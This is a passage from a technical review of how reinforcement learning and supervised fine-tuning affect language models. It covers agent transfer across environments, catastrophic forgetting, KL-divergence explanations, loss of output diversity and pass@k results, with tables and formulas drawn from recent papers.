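On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, so roughly a twelfth of the improvement carried over. Transfer varied widely. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points but lowered the ALFWorld score by almost 10. The WebShop score rose because both SearchQA and WebShop reward precise searches. After training, the agent searched for the key details, whereas before it tended to paste the whole instruction into the store's search box.

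Training on BabyAI gave the worst result. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list. Its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 in WebShop, which has no such list. RL had rewarded a shortcut that worked in training but failed in the new environment. SFT with fixed prompts had a similar problem in the card game.

ALFWorld and SearchQA were the hardest environments to transfer to. Both accept actions only in an exact format, and ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with the same message, "Nothing happens," so an agent trained in another environment gets no information about how to correct its mistakes.

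Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment after another, which worked better than direct transfer. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed (86.5 before, 86.3 after). Agents trained in all five environments in sequence did about as well as those trained on a mixture of all five, although their ALFWorld and SearchQA scores sometimes dropped during training.

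Training order made a large difference in environments the agent had never seen. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than agents trained in the reverse order. If developers know in advance that an environment is important, they can add it to training with little loss of performance elsewhere. But as the table shows, the benefit in environments nobody anticipated is small and unpredictable.

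*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examines what makes this benefit larger. Agents transferred better when their training environments gave them more information to process and required more planning. Realistic environments were not clearly better, since training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training on household chores did. Step-by-step thinking during RL also helped preserve performance in new domains, even when it did not improve performance in the training domain. SFT before RL reduced forgetting during RL but weakened transfer to domains that the SFT data had not covered.

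## Keeping earlier abilities: why training on a model's own answers changes it less

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several groups have found that RL causes less of it than SFT. This often counts as evidence that RL generalizes better, partly because researchers measure both retention and transfer by testing a fine-tuned model on tasks outside its training. Lambert, for example, groups "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" with two papers on forgetting under the heading of implicit regularization, which means that the training method itself limits how much the model changes, without an added penalty.

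Keeping earlier abilities is different from generalizing outside the training distribution, though. Low forgetting means little unless the model also learned the new task, so a fair comparison has to measure both forgetting and performance on the new task.

### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made such a comparison on four tasks in *RL's Razor*. In three, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. In the fourth, the robot-control model OpenVLA-7B learned to pick up a can in a simulator. RL used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The SFT examples came from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

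To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

Any method can forget less by learning less, for instance with a lower learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and drew a curve for each method through its best combinations of new-task and old-task scores. As new-task scores rose, old-task scores stayed almost flat with RL but fell with SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in old-task scores. In chemistry and tool use, SFT lowered old-task scores only a little at first, but a lot as the model approached its highest new-task scores. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off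 in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how a model formats its answers, as probably happened on HaluEval. To test for other changes, Shenfeld and colleagues compared each trained model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the original model. A score of 1 means that the same paragraphs lie close together in the trained model and the original. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although the two did about equally well on the new task, so SFT had changed more than the format of the answers.

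These curves still compare RL on a model's own answers with SFT on the answers of much stronger models, so they don't show whether the loss function or the answers caused the forgetting.

### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. This takes many training runs, so they built a toy task, ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

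The RL version rewarded any digit of the right parity. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. All these labels are correct, but the choice among correct digits was arbitrary.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original network to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against this divergence, the networks trained by RL and by both kinds of SFT fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). A similar curve for the language models had an R² of 0.71. How much training changed the network's parameters was a much worse predictor, with an R² of at most 0.58 in the toy task.

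Because a correlation across runs could have another cause, two further experiments changed the training answers while keeping the SFT loss. ParityMNIST is simple enough that one can calculate, for each picture, the distribution of correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL on both the digits and the clothing. In this toy task, then, forgetting depended on which correct answers the network learned to give.

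Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. They also don't know whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

### Why rewarding a model's own answers keeps it close

Suppose that the original model gives the correct answer A a probability of 0.30, another correct answer B a probability of 0.10, and wrong answers a total of 0.60. If RL removes the wrong answers and scales up the correct ones in proportion, A rises to 0.75 and B to 0.25. The KL divergence from the new model to the old one is then

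$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = 0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.30} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.10} = \ln\frac{1}{0.4} \approx 0.92.$$

No other policy that always answers correctly has a lower divergence. Training on an SFT dataset that always gives answer B would make the model just as accurate, but with more than twice the divergence.

| Model | A | B | Wrong | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
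| Original | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correct answers scaled up | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this proportional reweighting gives the fully correct policy closest to the old model, and that under certain conditions RL converges to the closest one the model can represent. But they use KL(new‖old) in the proof and KL(old‖new) in their forgetting curve. In the example, KL(old‖new) is infinite because the old model gives wrong answers that the new model never gives.

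Real models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the two directions can be compared by leaving some probability on wrong answers. If wrong answers keep 1% and the correct ones share the rest in their original ratio, KL(old‖new) is about 2.09. It rises to about 3.25 if B has 98% and A and the wrong answers have 1% each. For any fixed error rate, KL is smallest in both directions when the correct answers keep their original ratio, so the mismatch in direction does not undermine the argument. KL(new‖old) also predicted forgetting in the toy data, with an R² of 0.93, so those data barely distinguish the two directions.

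The conditions of the proof are a more serious limitation. The proof assumes that each round of training fits the reweighted answers almost completely before the model samples new ones, and that the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical shape, which it generally lacks for neural networks. Ordinary RL instead takes small steps. If a policy has one adjustable score (a logit) for each of the three outcomes, a small step raises A's score three times as much as B's, because the model gives A three times as often. A's share of the correct answers therefore rises above 75%. This means RL does not necessarily end at the closest correct policy, and its tendency to favour answers that are already common may also reduce variety.

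### Two directions of KL, and why the obvious prediction fails

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) began by using KL divergence to measure the model's distance from the optimal policy for the task, rather than from its starting point. In those terms, SFT minimizes forward KL and RL with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL. RL preserves old abilities better than SFT, although one would expect the opposite because only forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing answers the optimal policy would give.

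Chen and colleagues explored the conflict with a simulation in which the answers are points on a line. The optimal policy has two peaks. The old peak represents earlier abilities and holds 75% of the probability, and the new peak represents the new task. The forward KL version learned only from samples of the new peak, as SFT does on a new task, while the reverse KL version learned from the policy's own samples. The researchers trained each version until its coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

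The obvious prediction held when the policy was a single peak that started over the old one. Such a policy can reach the new task only by stretching or moving its peak, and its coverage of the old peak fell by 0.64 with forward KL and by 0.70 with reverse KL.

The result reversed when the policy itself had two peaks, one near the old peak and one partway to the new. Forward KL stretched the second peak towards the new data and then moved probability to it from the first, which reduced coverage of the old peak by 0.12. A lower learning rate prevented this, but the policy then failed to learn the new task. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the two-peak policy because it can already do many different things.

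*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a similar model in which both peaks are already in the right places and only their weights are left to learn. It proves that the forward KL from the new data rises steadily with the weight on the old peak, so the best weight for that peak is zero. Any probability on the old peak increases the loss because the data contain no examples of it. If the peaks hardly overlap, a policy that keeps a share $\beta$ of its probability on the old peak has a loss of about $\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$, which is 1.39 when $\beta$ is 75%.

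This suggests that putting old material back into the training data could reduce forgetting without RL. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced forgetting, and text the model had generated itself worked just as well.

Unlike a language model, the simulation has no prompts. Its two peaks compete for the same probability, whereas a language model can change its answers to chemistry questions without directly changing its answers about cooking. Training on chemistry can damage the cooking answers only through the parameters that both share. Reverse KL also did better in the simulation only over a limited range, and it began to cause forgetting too when Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further from the policy's second peak.

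### What the language-model experiments single out

Chen and colleagues then trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown. They measured forgetting as the average drop in score on five other tests. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the SFT answers, and a checker removed the incorrect ones. The table shows the two larger models. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that multiplies each answer's update by its reward, whereas GRPO first compares the reward to a group average. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

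| Model | Method | IFEval gain | Drop | MMLU gain | Drop | Countdown gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
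| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO caused far less forgetting than SFT in every comparison, and it also produced much larger gains on Countdown. SFT produced larger gains on instruction following, so the comparison there is less clear. RL also preserved open-ended conversation better. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 41.6% before training. It stayed between 41% and 43% after RL on each of the three tasks, but fell to 23.5%, 11.6% and 0% after SFT. The 0% win rate probably means that the model answered ordinary requests in the style of its training task, rather than that it had lost every skill those requests need.

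Two of the five tests behind the average drop, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measure safety. Chen and colleagues included them because earlier research had found that fine-tuning often weakens safety training. They report only the average across the five tests, but GRPO's average drop was 0.2 points or less in five of the six cases in the table. If both safety scores had fallen by 10 points, the other three scores would have had to rise by almost 7 points each to offset the loss.

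To find the cause, Chen and colleagues changed one feature of RL at a time. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE reduced learning, but forgetting mostly stayed low. This is weak evidence where the model barely learned, because a model that hardly changes has little to forget. Qwen on Countdown is a better test, because REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT there, 11.9 points compared with 10.4. REINFORCE caused no forgetting in that case, while SFT lost 29.2 points on other tasks.

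The remaining possible explanation is the use of on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current model. The result about the penalty also weakens the reverse KL explanation, which depends on a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and still found little forgetting.

### How fresh the answers have to be

If RL causes less forgetting because it trains on on-policy data, SFT on the model's own answers should also cause less. Chen and colleagues tested this. In "Self-SFT", the original model wrote up to five answers to each prompt, and the correct ones became a fixed dataset. This still caused severe forgetting. In "Iterative-SFT", the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. With two Qwen models on instruction following and general knowledge, this matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run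 produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

The explanation from Shenfeld and colleagues does not easily account for the failure of Self-SFT. Self-SFT trains on the original model's correct answers, which are a sample from exactly the reweighted distribution in the example with A and B, the fully correct policy closest to the original model. In ParityMNIST, training on labels from that distribution beat RL. But when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general knowledge, it lost 34.6 points elsewhere with Self-SFT, more than the 28.9 it lost with answers from the 70-billion-parameter model.

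One likely reason is that a few answers per prompt don't represent the whole distribution well. A picture in ParityMNIST has only ten possible labels, but a question has a vast number of possible written answers, and training repeatedly on five of them teaches the model those particular strings. GRPO also sampled five answers at a time, but it drew new ones at every step. The learning rate contributed too. Lowering it reduced the forgetting from Self-SFT, but the model then didn't reach the same target score, even after ten epochs.

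*TMS* (2026) describes the general problem as training a changing model on fixed supervision. Replacing the answers with new ones from the current model solves this only if the model can produce some correct answers. For tasks where it can't, *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) has the model revise its own failed answer with an expert's answer as a guide. SFT uses only revisions that a checker confirms are correct, and the model writes new ones as training proceeds. These revisions are closer to the model's own writing than the expert's answers are, and training on them reduced forgetting in models that handle images and text.

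### How well distance predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues also tested the link between forgetting and KL(old‖new), using their two smallest models. They found a correlation of only 0.52 (R² = 0.27). The table shows the average drop on other tasks, in points, with the KL divergence in parentheses.

| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
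| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

The correlation of 0.52 understates how closely divergence and forgetting are related within a task, because it pools all 18 results and divergences on Countdown are many times larger than on the other two tasks. Llama diverged by 70.6 during GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing, while Qwen diverged by only 3.0 during Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Calculated separately for each task from the same figures, the correlation is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

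But most of that comes from the large difference between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and SFT, the model that moved further from the original forgot less. KL divergence is therefore a good sign of whether a model was trained with RL or SFT, but in these experiments it was a poor predictor of which SFT dataset would cause less forgetting, which is what a developer choosing among datasets would need to know.

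A test on other data also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the divergence after teaching new facts to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in several ways. On one dataset, models with higher divergence tended to forget more. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six results, so neither finding is strong.

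### The explanation from negative examples

RL also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. GRPO does this by making those answers less likely. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same difference in retention but attributed it to how RL weights its updates. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret this explanation as a claim that negative examples protect old abilities.

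Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on the tasks had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, which was not part of the training, the model scored 47.5% before training, 30.6% after SFT and 48.3% after GRPO. Removing the KL penalty or the written reasoning barely changed the final accuracy on the seven tasks, although training without the penalty became unstable and needed several restarts.

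The size of the difference is uncertain because the SFT runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the RL runs. Models trained with RL also learned less on some tasks. On questions about medical images, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3%. ReMax, another RL algorithm that Lai and colleagues tried, protected general abilities less well than GRPO. It lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 35.4%, although the score held up when the test prompt did not ask for written reasoning.

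Lai and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a single update. They define its forgetting risk, $\mathcal{R}$, as its size in the directions of parameter space that matter most for old tasks. Under certain assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(\text{RL update})\big] = \operatorname{Var}(r)\,\mathcal{R}(\text{SFT update}) + \text{error}.$$

If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. An RL update should then carry at most about a quarter of the risk to earlier abilities that an SFT update does, and almost none when the model nearly always succeeds or fails.

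GRPO doesn't fit this theorem well, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the protective scaling. With two correct answers out of eight, the squared advantages average 0.19 without the division and exactly 1 with it. RLOO, a similar algorithm without the division, caused about as much forgetting as GRPO in the same experiments (2.1 points), so the scaling does not seem to be what protects old abilities.

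On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of negative examples by comparing GRPO and SFT with two other methods. One, "1–0 Reinforce", samples answers from the current model and learns only from the correct ones. The other, SimPO, is an offline preference method that learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers written by other models. The table shows how the four methods differ.

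| Method | Answers from the current model | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

The source of the answers had a large effect, while including wrong answers had little. The REINFORCE results of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this, because wrong answers there earn zero reward and so produce no update. The direct test covers only one task and one model with 3 billion parameters, but together the two experiments are good evidence that RL can retain old abilities without negative examples. They don't rule out that wrong answers from the model itself give some extra protection in other settings.

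### When RL forgets

Training a model on its own answers doesn't always preserve its earlier abilities. Jin and colleagues found that RL sometimes restored performance that SFT had damaged, but one GRPO run more than halved a model's score on graduate science questions.

A model trained with RL can even lose the ability to solve problems from its own training set. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) traces this to GRPO-style training, in which a problem stops contributing once the model solves it on every attempt. Updates from other problems can then gradually weaken the model's ability to solve it. Usually the model starts to fail some attempts, so the problem contributes again and the model relearns it, which wastes training. Sometimes the model changes so much that it no longer produces any correct answers. RL then has nothing to reward, and the ability does not come back.

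## Loss of output diversity

RL can make a model's answers more alike even when it leaves the model's earlier abilities intact. The extreme case is called mode collapse, in which nearly all the probability goes to one answer or style (a mode) even though others are just as good. Kirk and colleagues found that their RLHF model outscored SFT on unfamiliar inputs but wrote much less varied summaries. However, researchers later found that SFT can reduce variety more than RL does, that part of the loss is only the removal of bad answers, and that some newer RL methods improve both quality and variety.

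### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured variety in wording, meaning and logic. For wording, they counted distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length. For meaning, they used a separate network (Sentence-BERT) to turn each summary into a vector, and the score was one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. For logic, they used a classifier to detect whether sentences from two summaries implied or contradicted each other, and more contradictions gave a higher score.

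They applied each measure to the 16 summaries of a single post and to a set containing one summary of each post. A model that always summarizes a given post the same way has no variety for that prompt but can still vary widely across prompts. A model that writes every summary in the same style loses variety across prompts too.

RLHF produced much less variety than SFT in wording and meaning for a single prompt, and slightly less across prompts. Best-of-16 sampling, which uses the same reward model without RL, was about as varied as SFT across prompts, or more so, so the reward model alone does not explain RLHF's loss across prompts. The logical measure showed no meaningful difference between the methods. Initial tests on the instruction-following models also found no meaningful difference, and Kirk and colleagues suspect that measures designed for short texts work badly on long answers. Their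 evidence that RLHF reduces variety therefore comes only from summaries.

Strengthening the KL penalty in RLHF lowered both performance and the variety of outputs for a single prompt, even though the penalty keeps the policy close to the more varied SFT model. The trend must reverse at some point, because an extremely strong penalty would leave the SFT model and its variety unchanged.

### Why maximizing reward concentrates probability

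Suppose a prompt has two good answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the policy gives the first with probability $p$ and otherwise gives the second. The expected reward is

$$1.0\,p + 0.9\,(1-p) = 0.9 + 0.1\,p,$$

which is highest when $p$ is 1. Any difference in reward, however small, makes it optimal to drop the second answer completely.

A KL penalty softens this. The optimal policy under the penalty is the reference model with its high-reward answers scaled up, so the ratio between two answers is

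$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}.$$

The table applies this to the two answers, assuming that the reference model gives them equally often.

| Penalty strength β | Ratio of better to worse answer | Share of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |
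| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | effectively 100% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a common setting for β, the strength of the KL penalty. They argue that maximizing the objective itself produces collapse, so better optimization or more computation would not prevent it. The value of β mainly determines which answer the optimal policy favors. In one of their simulations, a common answer earned a reward of 0.75 and an answer about a seventh as common earned 1.0. The optimal policy favored the common answer when β was above about 0.13 and the rare one when it was below.

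Their argument also covers RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. The exponential factor is then 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers is the same as in the reference model. If that model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, for any β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a lack of diversity because they call a policy diverse only if all its high-reward answers have high probability. A policy can fail that standard without having lost any variety among its correct answers. For equal rewards, the argument therefore shows only that the objective never makes rare correct solutions relatively more common, not that it eliminates them. Actual training can still eliminate them, because small RL steps favor answers that are already common.

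The formula also doesn't explain why a stronger penalty reduced variety in the summarization experiment. When the reference model produces varied outputs, a larger β should usually preserve more of that variety, so the cause may be how PPO approached the optimum.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence instead. They argue that RL implicitly minimizes reverse KL to a target distribution, which lets a policy concentrate on some of the target's likely answers and neglect the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition holds only when the policy is too simple to match the target, as when a policy with one peak is fitted to a target with two. A flexible policy can match both peaks under either direction of KL, so diversity depends on whether the target itself has several peaks.

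Both groups propose changing the target. The target of Kruszewski and colleagues removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of the correct ones, as in the earlier example where answers A and B ended at 75% and 25%. GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be equally likely. They replace the reward of every answer above a quality threshold with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big),$$

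where $z$ is the good answer that the reference model gives most often. The bonus is larger for rarer answers. In the optimal policy it exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so A and B each get about half the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward less diverse outputs to maximizing expected reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. If there were only two possible answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, their probabilities would then be 53% and 47%.

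### How much of the loss comes from SFT

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, not with the base model, so they could not tell how much variety SFT had already removed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published an early and influential forum post about mode collapse in language models, which mistakenly attributed that model's repetitive answers to RLHF.

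Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter models in Olmo 3, a family of open models. The "Think" version went through SFT on 2.3 million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and RLVR. The "Instruct" version started from Think's SFT checkpoint and went through SFT on data from more sources, then DPO and RLVR. "RL-Zero" was trained with RLVR directly from the base model. None of the RL stages used a KL penalty.

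They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both versions that used it. RL caused little loss on average but a large loss on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

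RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because these models had barely improved on the base model, and training that changes a model little also removes little variety. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. RL may also be partly responsible for the narrowness of Think's SFT data, since DeepSeek trained R1 with RL before R1 generated any of the examples. The study doesn't contradict the finding about RLHF and summaries, because its RL stages used verifiable rewards.

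In the stage-by-stage results, the choice of SFT data affected when variety disappeared more than how much remained. Instruct started from Think's narrowed checkpoint, and SFT on broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed more, and both versions ended at about the same level.

On story prompts, Think's variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting distinct words would have missed much of this loss. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the lost variety, which suggests that training had built the narrowness into the model's parameters.

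### Counting only good answers

Some of the lost diversity is an improvement, because a model that makes fewer kinds of mistakes also scores lower on diversity. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. On instruction following, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The share that remained was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another.

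In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) included quality in their measure of diversity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and produced output on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different only if their outputs differed on at least one test input.

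RL-trained models had more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but so many more of their programs were valid that they scored higher on useful variety. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, 9 of them different, while an RL model writes 28, 15 of them different. The RL model repeats itself far more but gives the user more usable ideas. Preference-tuned models also scored higher on useful variety than the base models, whose apparent variety included many broken programs. For code, the comparison between SFT and RL used only three RL models, all from the Tulu 3 family, and most of them had also gone through DPO.

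The result for creative writing is harder to interpret because the score combines quality with diversity. A language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and a pair's score was the product of its two quality ratings and its dissimilarity. If both quality ratings rise from 0.5 to 0.8, their product rises from 0.25 to 0.64, so dissimilarity could fall by about 60% without lowering the score. RL models also outscored SFT models on this measure, but they scored much lower on dissimilarity alone. A writer would therefore prefer the RL model for a single good story, but perhaps not for ten different plots.

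### Whether RL expands what a model can solve

For problems with checkable answers, researchers often measure useful variety with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ include a correct one.

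Suppose a base model solves an easier problem in 30% of attempts and a harder one in 2%. If RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than base models with one attempt, but base models did better when both had many attempts. They argued that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve without extending the range of problems it can solve.

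Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reproduced the reversal but disputed the conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts each time a problem came up. The table shows pass@k in percent. BBG is their own method.

| Test | Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
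| MATH-500 | Base model | 64.5 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 | BBG | 75.6 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Base model | 7.4 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | BBG | 9.9 | 32.0 | 63.3 |

Their explanation is that most RLVR updates cannot raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, this suggests a success probability of about 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about $10^{-15}$. Further training on such a problem can only make the model more reliable, and it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favors. On two other mathematics tests, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

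Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved, so the average fell. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Because these updates have no correct answers to reinforce, they work by making the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers. Standard GRPO can't do this because it gets no training signal when every attempt fails.

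BBG builds on this result. It weights each problem by the amount that further training on it could raise pass@k, and skips problems that the model already solves often. It was the only method tested that matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four tests, but its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's. Stopping another RL method after 5 epochs instead of 20 also recovered part of the loss.

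The new evidence weakens the case that falling pass@k shows a fixed limit on what RL can teach, but it does not firmly establish that RL created new abilities. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a 77% chance that 256 attempts will all fail. The problem could therefore look unsolvable before training and solvable afterwards even if the model's ability had not changed. Chen and colleagues analyze this sampling noise, but they tested only 7-billion-parameter models trained on one dataset. On AIME 2025, BBG leads the base model by three problems out of just 30.

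The reversal doesn't always occur, either. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on four sets of competition problems. Average pass@128 rose from 50.2% to 53.4%, with clear gains on two sets and slight declines on the other two.

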